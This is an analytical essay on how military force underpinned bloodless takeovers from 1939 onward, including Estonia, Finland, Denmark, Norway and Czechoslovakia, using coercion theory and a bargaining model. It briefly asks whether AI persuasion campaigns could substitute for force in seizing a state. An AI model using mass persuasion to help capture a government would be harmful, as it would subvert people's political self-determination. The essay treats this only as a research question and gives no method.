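# Military force behind bloodless political takeovers, and whether AI persuasion could replace it

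## What a bloodless takeover is and what is claimed about it

In December 1945 a Soviet-sponsored government took power in Tabriz, the main city of Iran's Azerbaijan province, where some 30,000 Soviet troops had stayed after the war. The troops left in the spring of 1946. That December the Tabriz government collapsed within days of the Iranian army's advance, as Bruce Kuniholm writes in Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Azarbaijan v. History from 1941 to 1947*.

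Tabriz is one of several places that passed, or nearly passed, under foreign control between 1939 and 1981 with little or no fighting. People who lived through those years disagreed about the cause. George Kennan, who headed policy planning at the US State Department, credited skill. Kennan (1948) wrote in *Policy Planning Staff Memorandum* that the Kremlin's political warfare had become "the most refined and effective of any in history". He was asking for a covert American organisation, so he had a reason to rate the rival highly. The Soviet leader Joseph Stalin credited armies, if Milovan Djilas remembered him correctly. Djilas, a Yugoslav communist who had known Stalin and later broke with his own party, quoted him as saying of the Second World War, "Everyone imposes his own system as far as his army can reach." Time quoted the remark in *Stalin Still Lives* when Djilas's memoir came out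 in 1962.

Both men could be partly right. Testing their claims against the historical record requires separating force from technique, but the usual terms for these events don't distinguish between them.

### The terms

A bloodless takeover is a change in who controls a state, to a foreign power's advantage, with little or no fighting. In June 1940, for example, Estonia's government let in the Red Army under an ultimatum, and Estonia's army did not resist. The Soviet Union annexed the country in August. "Bloodless" describes only the transfer of power, and killing often came before or after it. Hensel (2023), in *Soviets Take Control of Eastern Europe*, counts the Soviet murder of some fifteen thousand captured Polish officers in 1940 among the steps that removed possible opponents of later Soviet control. Yugoslavia and Albania fall outside the definition because communist partisans there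 won power by fighting the German occupation.

Kennan defined political warfare as the use of "all the means at a nation's command, short of war" to reach national ends. He listed open measures, such as alliances and the Marshall Plan (American economic aid to Europe), and hidden ones, such as secret support for friendly groups abroad. But his definition also covers an army that stands outside a capital and never fires, so part of what he admired in Soviet political warfare may have been the threat of the Red Army.

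Subversion is the weakening or capture of a state's institutions from within, on behalf of an outside power. In April 1948, the Yugoslav party accused the Soviet Union of it, complaining that Soviet intelligence was recruiting Yugoslav army officers and officials and spreading suspicion about the country's leaders. Moscow denied the charge. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The Yugoslav Exception* reproduces the exchange. Some scholars define subversion more narrowly. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), the security researcher Lennart Maschmeyer defines it as secretly infiltrating a system of rules and practices and turning it against its owner. That definition would exclude much of what happened in Eastern Europe after 1945, when communist ministers openly took charge of police forces, so the broader one suits the period better.

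Compellence is the use of a threat to make someone do something, as in the Soviet ultimatum to Lithuania in June 1940, which demanded a new government and free entry for the Red Army. Deterrence is the use of a threat to stop someone from acting. British and American troops had that effect at Trieste, the Adriatic port that Yugoslavia claimed in 1945. In a letter of May 1948, published in *Letters to the Communist Party of Yugoslavia and Other Documents* (2025), the Soviet party told the Yugoslavs that only a war against the British and Americans could have won the city, and that the Soviet Union could not begin another war so soon after the last. The Soviet leaders were answering a complaint that they had traded away an ally's interests, so the letter is weak evidence of what they would have risked in 1945. It does show that they thought a fellow communist ought to accept the presence of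 Western troops as an excuse.

### Four kinds of coercive backing

Coercive backing is the force that supports a political bid for power, as the Red Army did in Tabriz. It came in four kinds, and many bids had more than one.

- Occupation. A foreign army holds the country or part of it. In Eastern Europe after the war, as Hensel notes, the Soviet Union decided when elections took place and which groups could take part.
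- Troops at the border. An army stands outside, ready to enter. In March 1939 German divisions were drawn up around what remained of Czechoslovakia while Hitler, in Berlin, pressed its president to sign the country away.
- Stronger local armed units. Police, militia or partisans inside the country answer to the party that is making the bid. In Prague in February 1948 the Communist Party controlled the police and had an armed factory militia, although Soviet troops had left Czechoslovakia in late 1945.
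- A threat that leaders believe without any of these. They give way because they expect force they cannot see. It may be far off, exaggerated or invented.

The last kind is by far the hardest to check. Garrisons and troop movements leave records, but historians have to infer beliefs from what people wrote and said. A politician who gave in has good reason to exaggerate the threat when he writes his memoirs twenty years later.

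### Europe from the pact to the Cominform

On 23 August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact. A secret protocol divided the lands between them into spheres of influence, areas where each promised to let the other act freely. After an amendment that September, the Soviet sphere included Finland, Estonia, Latvia, most of Lithuania, eastern Poland and the Romanian province of Bessarabia. Under the pact, neither power would help the small states between them against the other. By the time Germany broke the pact by invading in June 1941, the Soviet Union had annexed the three Baltic states, eastern Poland, parts of Finland, Bessarabia and northern Bukovina.

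The Red Army came back west in 1944. Hensel writes that when the war in Europe ended, Soviet forces occupied the territories that Moscow wanted to dominate.

| Territory | Forces on the ground in May 1945 |
|---|---|
| Poland, Romania, Bulgaria, Hungary | Red Army |
| Czechoslovakia | Red Army in most of the country, American troops in the west; both left before the end of 1945 |
| Germany | Red Army in the east; American, British and French troops in the west |
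| Austria | Red Army in Vienna and the east; Western troops in the west and south |
| Yugoslavia, Albania | Their own communist partisans |
| Finland | The Finnish army, with a Soviet base at Porkkala, near Helsinki |
| France, Italy | American and British troops alongside national forces |
| Greece | British troops alongside the Greek government's forces |
| Iran | Red Army in the north, British troops in the south |

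In October 1944 Churchill and Stalin had also agreed on shares of influence in much of this region: the Soviet Union would have 90 per cent in Romania, 75 in Bulgaria, 10 in Greece, and 50 in Yugoslavia and Hungary. These shares mostly matched the positions of the armies, so it is hard to say whether the agreement or the armies mattered more. Hungary is a partial exception, because the first figures gave each side half, but the Red Army held the whole country and the communists ruled it by 1948.

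Allied Control Commissions supervised the governments of the defeated countries on behalf of the victors. Their officers worked in the capitals, checked that ministers carried out the armistice terms (reparations, the arrest of war criminals, the banning of organisations the victors considered fascist) and could issue further demands. Soviet officers ran the commissions in Romania, Bulgaria, Hungary and Finland, and the Western Allies ran the one in Italy. A commission could give a foreign power influence over daily government even without a general occupation, as in Finland.

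Communist parties were the other instrument. They were disciplined and took their line from Moscow, formally until 1943, when Stalin dissolved the international body that had directed them. Hensel describes their usual route to power in Eastern Europe. The communists joined a "national front" with other parties and often absorbed parts of the left. They isolated the centre and the right, put some of their leaders on trial and drove others abroad. Meanwhile they filled the security services with their own people, and finally they held an election with a single list of candidates. Hensel adds that the ruling parties represented only a very small minority everywhere, which is too strong for Czechoslovakia, where the communists won 38 per cent of the vote in 1946.

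In September 1947 nine of these parties set up the Cominform (Communist Information Bureau), through which Moscow coordinated them. Its members were the Soviet, Polish, Czechoslovak, Hungarian, Romanian, Bulgarian and Yugoslav parties and the two large Western ones, the French and the Italian. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, representatives of all but the Yugoslav party, which refused to attend, met in Bucharest in June 1948 and condemned the Yugoslav leadership. Their resolution also called on loyal communists in Yugoslavia to make their leaders admit their mistakes, or to replace those leaders.

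This attempt to change a government by party authority alone failed. Josip Broz Tito, the Yugoslav leader, had no Soviet garrison in his country, and his own men ran the army and the police. They had already arrested two members of the party's central committee who sided with Moscow. Tito stayed in power until he died in 1980. The episode fits the view that words achieve little without force, but Tito also had standing from winning a war at home, and one cannot tell from this case how much that mattered.

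### Three versions of the claim

The claim, put in a form testable against cases, is that attempts at a bloodless takeover between 1939 and 1981 mostly succeeded when they had coercive backing and mostly failed when they lacked or lost it. People who accept this may mean any of three things by it, and each needs different evidence.

They may mean that force was necessary, so that no bid succeeded without coercive backing. This would be false if even one government had passed into foreign hands with no army in the country or at its border, no stronger armed faction inside it, and no expectation of attack among its leaders. The 1948 takeover of Czechoslovakia is a counterexample if only a foreign army inside the country counts as backing, but not if police and militia count too. The wider definition makes the claim easier to defend but less informative, since it is hard to seize any government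 without some control over the people who carry guns. Counting threats that leaders believed in also makes the claim harder to refute, because a defender can always say afterwards that the losers must have been afraid of something. Such a threat should therefore count only where records from the time show that leaders expected force.

A stronger reading is that force was sufficient, so that a takeover followed wherever there was coercive backing. This would be false if a foreign army had occupied a country for years and then left it under a freely elected government. Eastern Austria, where Soviet troops stayed until 1955, is an obvious case to check. Iran already counts against this reading, because Soviet troops had been in the north since August 1941 without giving Moscow control of the government in Tehran.

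The third possibility is that force mattered more than subversion. No single case can settle this comparison. The claim would be weaker if, among countries under similar military pressure, takeovers were more likely where the local communist party was stronger. It would also be weaker if strong parties without an army behind them won about as often as weak parties with one.

Eastern Europe in 1945 is a poor test of this last version, because the Red Army, the Soviet-run commissions, Western acquiescence and the communist organisers were all present at once. The more useful cases are countries that had some of these but not others. France and Italy had mass communist parties but no Soviet troops. Finland had a Soviet-run commission but no occupation. In Iran, the Soviet army withdrew while the government it had protected was still in place. But where Soviet force was absent, another power's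 was often present. Djilas reported that Stalin wrote off the communist rising in Greece, saying that Britain and the United States would never let it cut their line of communication through the Mediterranean and adding, "And we have no navy." A bid that fails in such a place may have failed because it had no army behind it or because its opponents did.

Stalin also gave both military and political causes for the trouble in Tabriz. In *Letter, I. V. Stalin to Cde. Pishevari* (1946), written on 8 May, he told Ja'far Pishevari, the head of the Tabriz government, that he could have counted on success if Soviet troops had remained. He then blamed conditions in Iran, where the workers were few and badly organised, the peasants were not yet active, and no lost war had weakened the government. Stalin was justifying himself to an ally he had just let down, and he may have chosen his reasons accordingly.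 Still, he implied that troops could have made up for the lack of a revolution, which is close to saying that force mattered more than local conditions. But Kuniholm argues in Encyclopaedia Iranica that the movement was not simply a Soviet creation, because many Azeris had real grievances about centralisation, corruption and discrimination by Tehran.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect subversion alone to disappoint. Maschmeyer argues that the features that make it look easy, its secrecy and its use of the adversary's own institutions, take effort to achieve, and that this effort forces a trade-off between speed, the intensity of the effects and control over them. An operation that gains on one of these tends to lose on the other two. His evidence in the article is a study of five major disruptive cyber operations in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, so it bears on takeovers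 of the 1940s only by analogy. His later book, *Subversion*, concludes that in most circumstances subversion is too slow, too weak or too volatile to be of strategic value. That conclusion is about subversion as an alternative to war, whereas communist parties in Eastern Europe usually had an army as well.

### The question about AI

The propaganda and party work in these cases needed large numbers of people. AI systems that can argue with millions of individuals at once might do some of that work, and there are two views of how this could affect takeovers. The substitution view is that persuasion could deliver a takeover with no coercive backing. The reduction view is that persuasion only reduces the force, risk or time involved. If the substitution view is right, a sufficiently persuasive campaign could have kept Pishevari's government in power in Tabriz after the last Soviet soldier had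 gone. On the reduction view, the government would still have needed soldiers, though perhaps fewer or for a shorter time.

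## How the threat of force changes a government's decision

A government that receives a threat has to compare what it would keep by giving in with what it would risk by refusing. An army can change the result of that comparison without firing a shot. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished two uses of force. The first, which he called brute force, is taking something directly, for example by occupying a port, and it depends only on being stronger than the opponent. The second is the power to hurt, which means harming people, or threatening to, until they hand the port over. It works through the victim's choices, so the victim must have something to lose and must believe that he can keep it by complying.

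A foreign power that wants a working country needs a lot of cooperation, which brute force cannot produce. A frightened government can provide it by telling its officials to stay at their desks and its soldiers to stay in barracks, and its president can sign the treaty. Because a threat can secure this cooperation without bloodshed, a lack of bloodshed is poor evidence that force played no part. Schelling wrote that violence is "most successful when it is threatened and not used". His example is Denmark, which submitted because of German violence but came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards.

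The pain also has to matter to the people who decide. In 1940 Churchill worried that German bombing would make Londoners panic. Schelling observed that the bombs were pure violence to the people underneath, but to the government they meant disrupted transport and absence from work, and a few casualties were not going to change its policy. A campaign that terrifies a population may therefore fail to change its government's decision, although it can still weaken the country's defence.

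### Why compelling is harder than deterring

Schelling proposed the word "compellence" in the book's next chapter, "The Art of Commitment". A state that deters can set up its defences and wait for the other side to make the first move, whereas a state that compels usually has to act first and keep acting until the other side complies. Schelling pointed out that this makes the deadline hard to set, because a target given too little time cannot comply and one given too much has no need to.

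A compellent demand is also harder to define than a deterrent one. "Stay out" is clear, but a demand for cooperation or a friendly government could mean almost anything. A target that wants to comply may not know how much it has to do.

The hardest part of making a threat work is assurance, the promise that compliance will bring relief. Schelling argued that a threat gives its target a choice only if the target believes it will be punished for refusing and won't be punished for complying. A state that is deterring an enemy confirms this promise every day it doesn't attack, but one that demands territory has to promise that it won't come back for more, which it can hardly prove in advance without a long record of keeping its word. In February 1938, for example, Hitler told Austria's chancellor, Kurt Schuschnigg, that a single order would sweep away the Austrian frontier defences. Schuschnigg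 gave cabinet posts to the men Hitler wanted, but German troops marched in the next month anyway.

The political scientist Alexander George studied similar threats, which he called coercive diplomacy. In his account, a full ultimatum has three parts: a demand, a deadline and a threat of punishment severe enough to make complying the better choice. The government making the threat can also offer an inducement, such as a concession on another matter, to make acceptance easier. George reserved the term for defensive uses, such as getting an aggressor to withdraw, and called the method blackmail when an aggressor used it. Most of the threats behind bloodless takeovers would be blackmail in his terms, but they have the same parts.

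Todd Sechser (2011) found in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* that compellent threats rarely carry an explicit deadline, since leaders like to keep their options open. He disagreed with Schelling, who thought every such threat needed one. Sechser thought researchers should test whether deadlines help instead of assuming they do.

An aggressor can avoid some of these difficulties by asking for very little at a time. Schelling compared these "salami tactics" to how a child behaves when his parents tell him not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades, and never does anything different enough from the step before to punish. The tactic can fail when the other side reacts sooner than expected. Schelling thought the Korean War might have begun as such a probe, which its planners hoped would be too small to bring an American response.

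### A worked illustration

A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate how these factors combine. It adapts the "costly lottery" that Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* takes from earlier work. In that version, the target's refusal always leads to a war in which both sides suffer losses and the winner takes everything. Real governments may doubt that refusal will bring war, so the version here adds the probability of an attack.

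- V is the value of independence to the people who decide.
- Y is what they expect to have left after yielding.
- p is the chance of holding out if the attack comes.
- C is the cost of the war to them, whether they win or lose.
- t is the chance, as they see it, that refusal brings an attack.

If an attack comes, refusing is worth pV − C. If none comes, the country keeps its independence, worth V. The government therefore yields when

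Y > t(pV − C) + (1 − t)V

which is the same as

t > (V − Y) / (V(1 − p) + C).

The numerator is what the government gives up by yielding. The denominator is its expected loss from an attack, counting both the chance of losing independence and the harm from the war itself. The table uses V = 100, Y = 40 and C = 20 and shows the value of refusing for several combinations of p and t. The government yields wherever that value is below 40.

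| Chance of holding out (p) | t = 0 | t = 0.1 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 | Yields once t passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100 | 95 | 75 | 55 | never |
| 0.5 | 100 | 93 | 65 | 37 | about 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 90 | 50 | 10 | 0.6 |

A government with a 70 per cent chance of holding out against an attack refuses to yield even if it is certain the attack will come, because fighting is worth 50 to it and yielding only 40. If its chance of holding out is 50 per cent, it yields only if it is fairly sure the attack will come. If its chance is 20 per cent, it yields once an attack looks somewhat more likely than not.

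Suppose that foreign agents demoralise the army so badly that p falls from 0.7 to 0.2. If the government puts the chance of attack, t, at 0.9, the value of refusing falls by 45 points, from 55 to 10, and the government changes its mind. If it puts t at 0.1, the value falls by 5 points and the government still refuses. The drop is proportional to t, so the campaign has no effect when t = 0, because a government that expects no attack doesn't need to care whether its army would fight.

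### What subversion can change

Subversion can change four of these quantities. It lowers p when officers become demoralized, strikes block the railways or saboteurs cut telephone lines. It raises t when ministers come to believe an attack is near, whether or not the belief is true.

It can also raise Y by persuading the government that yielding would leave it with a lot. Promises to respect parliament, the churches and private property do this, as do private promises to ministers about their own careers. If Y rises from 40 to 80 while p stays at 0.5, the government yields once t passes 0.29 instead of 0.86. Salami tactics have a similar effect, because each small demand leaves most of the country's independence in place. A demand that takes 10 of the 100 points leaves Y at 90, so the government yields once t passes about 0.14.

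The last quantity is V, the value the deciders put on independence. If V is 60 instead of 100, with Y still at 40 and p at 0.5, the threshold drops to 0.4. If V is below 40, there is no threshold, and the deciders hand the country over without any threat because they prefer the result to independence.

With no force behind a takeover, t is zero and the condition for yielding shrinks to Y > V. The people in charge must come to prefer foreign control, or people who already prefer it must replace them. A free election could in principle replace them, but a party that loses the election needs another way into office, usually control of the police or a militia. Persuasion without force, whether by people or by AI systems, would have to change who decides or what they want, not just convince a country that its army is useless.

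### How often military threats succeed

Sechser's dataset gives a rough idea of how often open threats work. He collected 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something material, such as its borders or its policy, and threatened military force if it refused. Troop movements that accompanied the demand could count as the threat. He left out threats between states already at war, threats against rebels and other non-state groups, and cases where the threatening state had already seized what it wanted. He included bluffs, because a bluff that looks obvious in retrospect may not have looked that way at the time.

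The target complied in full in 87 of the 210 episodes, or 41.4 per cent. Sechser compared this with two studies of deterrence, in which the success rates were about 59 and 50 per cent. He called the comparison tentative because states may choose to deter and to compel in quite different circumstances.

Targets fully complied in 81 of the 162 episodes where the challenger mobilised or made some other show of force, but in only 6 of the 48 where it did not. We would expect this difference if troop movements raise t. But states may mobilise mainly when they are determined to fight, and a target might have recognised that determination without the troops.

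Challengers that spent more on their armed forces than the target succeeded less often than the rest, in 36.2 per cent of 163 episodes compared with 59.6 per cent of 47. These figures are not adjusted for other differences between the episodes. Strong states may pick harder fights, and weak targets that would submit to a threat may give in before one is made.

The collection is an imperfect guide to bloodless takeovers. It includes the Soviet demands of 1939 on Finland and the Baltic states and Hitler's demand for Austrian cabinet posts, but only 23 of the episodes involved a change of leaders or regime, and Sechser reports no separate success rate for them. A bigger problem is that he excludes unspoken demands. He thought this would do little harm because it is difficult to hint at a demand for a specific action. That seems right for two governments dealing at a distance, but it is less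 convincing for an occupied country, where a foreign officer could privately tell a minister what he would like done. Sechser's rules would also leave out a party militia that threatens its own government, as in Prague in 1948. The 41.4 per cent figure therefore describes open ultimatums between states, and quiet pressure from a garrison may well succeed more often.

### Why bargaining fails

Threats often fail, which is puzzling because war harms both sides. Suppose the attacker and the defender each value the country at 100, have an even chance of winning, and would lose 20 by fighting, whoever wins. Fighting is then worth 30 to each side. Any settlement that leaves the defender with between 30 and 70, and the attacker with the rest, is better for both than a war.

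In *Rationalist explanations for war*, James Fearon asked why rational governments would fail to reach such a settlement. One of his two main answers is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has a reason to misrepresent them. An attacker who puts p, the defenders' chance of winning, at 0.5 may demand 60 of the 100 points, expecting the defenders to settle for 40. If the defenders know that p is 0.7, they will refuse, but their warnings about how hard they would fight will sound to the attacker like ordinary bargaining.

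Fearon's other answer is that a government may be unable to commit to keeping the bargain. Powell (2006) argued that disputes over indivisible things are commitment problems too, which would include disputes over independence if it cannot be divided. Two rivals could avoid a war by drawing lots for a country, if each trusted the other to accept the result.

Strong states find it especially hard to commit to making no further demands. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) observed that states usually threaten much weaker ones and still often fail. He argued that a target that gives in gains a reputation for doing so, which is more dangerous when the challenger is powerful enough to return with further demands. Suppose the government in the illustration sees an even chance that a second demand will take everything it has left. Y then falls from 40 to 20. At p = 0.5 the government no longer yields,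 and at p = 0.2 the threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.8. A challenger that foresees this has a reason to ask for less. In his bargaining study, however, Sechser found that greater power emboldens states to make larger and riskier demands.

Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, describes an assurance dilemma in which the steps that make a threat more believable also make it harder to believe the promise to hold back if the target complies. An army massed on a border to enforce one demand can also enforce the next. Pauly adds that a target may face other demands from the same state, or punishment from other hostile states even if it concedes, and that a concession can reveal information that invites new threats. His evidence comes from disputes over nuclear weapons programmes in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, where secrets matter more than they would in a demand for a change of ministers.

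In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue that power strengthens a state's threats but weakens its assurances, so powerful states need a reputation for restraint. They tested this by surveying US citizens about an imaginary dispute with China, a situation quite different from that of a cabinet with foreign divisions at its border.

Other researchers doubt that fear of future demands matters so much. Treisman (2004) pointed out that if a state with several enemies and limited resources appeases one of them, it may save its strength and deter the others better. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, a study of American presidents' threats and mobilisations since 1970 based on more than 124,000 archival documents, also calls theories of reputation and assurance into question. But few of the governments in that study can have feared annexation, which was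 a real prospect for a small neighbour of Germany or the Soviet Union in 1939.

Assurance also matters less where resistance is hopeless. If p is zero, the government in the illustration yields once t passes about 0.83, even if it expects to keep nothing, because refusing would add the cost of a war to the same loss. This may help explain how a state that few people trusted could still make governments yield in countries where its army was already present.

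### Divided governments, honour and error

The illustration treats a government as one person with one set of values, but members of real cabinets expect very different things from a takeover. One minister may expect prison and another the premiership, so Y is low for the first and high for the second. A foreign power might then need to win over only the person who commands the police or the one whose signature makes the transfer legal. The averages may therefore understate the value of subversion against a divided government, although a minister who changes sides may do so because he can see which way the armies are moving.

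Honour is also difficult to include in this model. Dafoe, Renshon and Huth review a long line of research on reputation and status as motives for war. Sechser cites the argument that a compellent threat humiliates its target more than a deterrent one does, and the psychological finding that people resist losing what they have. One could count humiliation as a reduction in Y, but some leaders would refuse whatever the value of t. A hopeless fight can also be rational because, as Schelling argued, it can make the next aggressor expect heavy losses. He gave Finland's resistance to the Soviet Union as an example.

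Governments also misjudge p and t. In 1939 Stalin believed the Finns would not dare resist him, and Sechser thinks both sides overestimated their bargaining strength. A historian who works backwards from the outcome can easily credit leaders with estimates they never made. The leaders' papers from the time, where they survive, are better evidence.

Finally, the illustration assumes that a government loses nothing by refusing unless it is attacked, which is often wrong. In June 1945 French troops occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy and announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman stopped issuing supplies to the French army, which depended on them completely, and the French withdrew. A small country that gets its coal or grain from the power making the demand can lose heavily by refusing even when t is zero.

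## Small states that yielded and small states that fought, 1939–1940

Between March 1939 and April 1940, five small states faced demands from a much stronger neighbour that was ready to invade. Czechoslovakia, Estonia and Denmark gave in, while Finland and Norway refused. Estonia and Finland both faced the Soviet Union, and Denmark and Norway both faced Germany, at nearly the same time within each pair. Their different responses must therefore come mostly from the countries themselves and what their leaders believed.

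### Estonia and Finland in autumn 1939

In mid-September 1939 a Polish submarine escaped from Tallinn, where the Estonians had interned it. A week later Estonia's foreign minister, Karl Selter, arrived in Moscow to sign a trade agreement. Vyacheslav Molotov, his Soviet counterpart, told him that Estonia was endangering Soviet security and would have to accept a military alliance, with Soviet naval and air bases on its soil. Selter and another delegate kept a record of the talks, published as *Minutes of the Soviet-Estonian Negotiations for the Mutual Assistance Pact of 1939* (1968). In their account, Molotov asked Selter not to compel the Soviet Union to use force. He added that Britain could do nothing in the Baltic and that Germany was busy with the war in the west.

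Selter consulted his government and returned on 27 September with its agreement to negotiate. Molotov now asked for more, saying that an unknown submarine had sunk a Soviet steamer and that the Red Army therefore had to station 35,000 men around Estonia and protect the country's internal order too. Selter called this an occupation. Stalin joined them, cut the number to 25,000 and agreed to keep the troops on the bases. He also dropped the demand for a permanent base in Tallinn in return for two years' use of its harbour. But 25,000 men were still about twice Estonia's peacetime army, and Stalin refused to go lower, saying the Estonians might surround and destroy a small force. They signed at midnight on 28 September. Stalin told Selter that what had happened to Poland could have happened to Estonia.

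The Soviet threat to Estonia was real. According to *Estonia in WW2* (2022), on the blog Estonian History, the Soviet Union had massed more than 130,000 soldiers and 1,400 tanks on the border and planned to attack early on 29 September. Estonia had not mobilised and had 12,500 soldiers and 31 tanks. Histclo's *World War II* gives different counts, with 160,000 Soviet soldiers but only 600 tanks, and puts a fully mobilised Estonian army at about 100,000. In *Testimony of Estonia's Foreign Minister Karl Selter* (1968), Selter recalled that Molotov telephoned an order to stand down as soon as they had agreed, and that Estonian border troops then saw Soviet tanks pull back. Selter wrote this in exile in 1953 and had an interest in showing that he had no choice, but the planned date of the attack fits his account.

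Estonia was also alone. Soviet warships had controlled the waters off its coast since 19 September. When Selter's envoy asked Latvia, Estonia's ally, what it would do, the foreign minister replied that if Moscow made the same demands of him, he saw hardly any solution but to sign.

On 5 October 1939, the Soviet Union invited Finland to talks. According to *Stalin's Finland Fiasco* (1985), by the political scientist Gene Keyes, Stalin wanted to lease a naval base at Hanko, on the south coast, and to acquire four islands in the Gulf of Finland. He also wanted to move the border, then 32 kilometres from Leningrad, to 70 kilometres from the city, and he offered twice as much land elsewhere in exchange. Finland mobilised before it negotiated, and then conceded little. The talks ended on 13 November, and the Red Army attacked on 30 November.

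| | Estonia | Finland |
|---|---|---|
| Main demand | Alliance and bases | Leased base, islands and a new border |
| Army during the talks | About 12,500, not mobilised | Roughly 300,000 after mobilisation |
| Ground | Mostly flat, few fortifications | Forest, lakes and few roads, with a fortified line near Leningrad |
| Way out | Soviet navy offshore; Latvia to the south | Land border with Sweden |
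| Time from first demand to answer | Four days | About a month |
| What most ministers expected after a refusal | Invasion | More pressure, but no war |

Finland's leaders disagreed about making concessions to the Soviet Union. Marshal Mannerheim, who chaired the Defence Council, had urged the government to offer islands and a change to the border. Juho Paasikivi, its negotiator, also favoured concessions, but the prime minister, Aimo Cajander, and the foreign minister, Eljas Erkko, did not. According to Keyes, Erkko advised Paasikivi to forget that Russia was a great power when he sent him to Moscow. On 26 November the Soviets staged a shelling on their own side of the border and blamed the Finns, but the cabinet still thought this was a move in a war of nerves.

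In terms of the earlier illustration, the Estonians put the chance of an attack close to 1 and their chance of holding out close to 0. Most Finnish ministers thought an attack unlikely, so refusing the Soviet demands seemed to carry little risk. Mannerheim, who knew the army's weaknesses best, wanted to settle.

Doubt that the Soviet Union would attack better explains why Finland refused Soviet demands than why it fought. That doubt ended when Soviet aircraft bombed Helsinki. A new Finnish cabinet was willing to concede more, but Moscow ignored its offers, leaving it little choice but to fight or surrender unconditionally.

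The Finns also had a reason to refuse even if they believed the threat. They would have lost their fortifications under the new border, and they feared that Stalin would then return with larger demands. Estonia's experience suggests they were right to worry. Selter recalled that a Soviet military delegation arrived in Tallinn four days after the signing and asked for bases in two inland towns and for airfields that the pact did not mention. Molotov dropped the demand for bases in the inland towns but kept the one for airfields, and the Estonians gave in again.

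### Denmark and Norway on 9 April 1940

At 4.15 a.m. on 9 April 1940, German troops crossed Denmark's land border while others landed from ships, some of them in Copenhagen, and bombers flew over the capital. The government decided at 6.00 to stop fighting. Bunkermuseum Hanstholm's *9th April 1940* counts 16 Danish dead and two or three German, although some estimates of the Danish dead run to 100. According to Aarhus University's account of the period, Peter Munch, the foreign minister, announced that the government would go on running the country under protest.

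By then the Germans were already inside Copenhagen. According to an account reproduced by the history website PHDN, about 800 soldiers blew open the gate of the city's old fortress, captured the surprised garrison and went on to the royal palace. Danish leaders had given up on serious defence well before. Warfare History Network quotes the prime minister, Thorvald Stauning, asking what the point of it was. After the war began, his government halved the army to 15,450 men, and by April about half of those were conscripts with two months' service.

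In Oslo that morning the German envoy handed over almost the same demands as his colleague in Copenhagen. Norway was hardly better prepared than Denmark. Its army was small, and its cabinet mobilised so clumsily that some call-up notices went out by post. But an old fortress in the Oslo fjord sank the cruiser *Blücher*, which was carrying troops and staff sent to seize the capital. This gave the king, the cabinet and parliament time to leave by train. They had a long, mountainous country to retreat into, and British, French and Polish troops landed to help.

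The Allies pulled out in early June because Germany was defeating France. The king and his ministers left for Britain on 7 June, and the army in Norway capitulated three days later. WW2 Days' *Hitler Orders Conquest of Neutral Denmark, Norway* puts the German killed and wounded at 5,296 in Norway and 203 in Denmark. The figure for Denmark looks high beside the museum's two or three dead, but German losses were far higher in Norway by either count.

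### What Quisling did for the Germans

Vidkun Quisling led Nasjonal Samling, a fascist party that had won under 2 per cent of the vote in Norway's 1936 election. He had met Hitler in December 1939 and suggested a coup, but the German plan of attack did not depend on him. On the evening of 9 April he announced on Oslo radio that he had formed a government, and he ordered Norwegians to stop resisting. Hitler decided to back him.

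That same day, Norway's parliament had agreed to explore terms with the Germans. When the German envoy, Curt Bräuer, met King Haakon on 10 April, he insisted that the king appoint Quisling. Haakon told his ministers that he would abdicate rather than do so, and the cabinet refused the demand. The next day, German aircraft bombed the village where the king and cabinet were staying.

Quisling's broadcast confused some officers and officials, which helped the invaders a little. But it also meant that Bräuer could no longer offer what the Germans had offered in Copenhagen, an occupation under the legal government. Norway might have refused that too, since the cabinet had rejected the first German demands before dawn on 9 April, many hours before Quisling went on the air. Still, his claim to office made a compromise much harder to accept.

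The Germans dropped Quisling on 15 April, after six days, and replaced him in the occupied area with an administrative council appointed by the Norwegian Supreme Court. They made him head of a puppet government only in February 1942, after holding the whole country for a year and a half. WW2 Days puts the number of Norwegian collaborators during the occupation at 40,000, so most of Quisling's followers joined him after the German army had won.

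### President Hácha in Berlin

Czechoslovakia had already lost most of its defences when the last threat came, because the Munich agreement of September 1938 had given Germany the fortified Czech borderlands. In October Hitler told his forces to be ready to smash the rest of the country at any time. According to Peter Demetz's *Prague in Danger*, František Moravec, the head of Czech army intelligence, warned in March 1939 that an occupation was imminent, but the government did not believe him. At noon on 14 March the Slovak parliament voted for independence with German support. That evening Emil Hácha, an elderly judge who had been president for less than four months, reached Berlin by train.

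Hitler received Hácha, the Czech president, at 1.15 a.m. According to Walther Hewel's minutes, *Record of a meeting between Hitler and Czech president Hacha*, Hácha opened by praising Hitler's ideas. He said he had wondered whether independence was good for his country, and pleaded for the Czechs to keep a national life of their own. Hitler answered that his army would march in at six o'clock, and that the Czechs would have autonomy if they let it pass. If they fought, he said, he would withdraw the offer and destroy their army in two days, with a German division for every Czech battalion.

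Hácha said that resistance would be foolish and asked how he could hold back a whole nation within four hours. He also asked whether Germany wanted only to disarm the Czech army, since there might be another way to do that. Hitler replied that his decision was irrevocable.

At 2.15 Hácha and his foreign minister withdrew to settle the wording with Hitler's subordinates. Hewel did not record what they said, but an American prosecutor at Nuremberg later reconstructed it from British and French diplomatic papers (PHDN reproduces the court transcript). Hácha was so exhausted that he needed a doctor. Hermann Göring, who commanded the German air force, told him that if any Germans died, half of Prague would be in ruins within two hours.

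Göring more or less confirmed this. Henderson (1939) reported in *Extract from letter from Sir Nevile Henderson to Lord Halifax* that Göring did not deny the threat. Göring's excuse was that Hácha had been willing to sign all along, and that he himself had mentioned bombing only when the Czechs could not promise that every battalion would hold its fire.

Hácha signed at 3.55 according to Radio Prague International's *March 15, 1939*, or at 4.30 according to the prosecutor. Czech radio then told the population not to resist.

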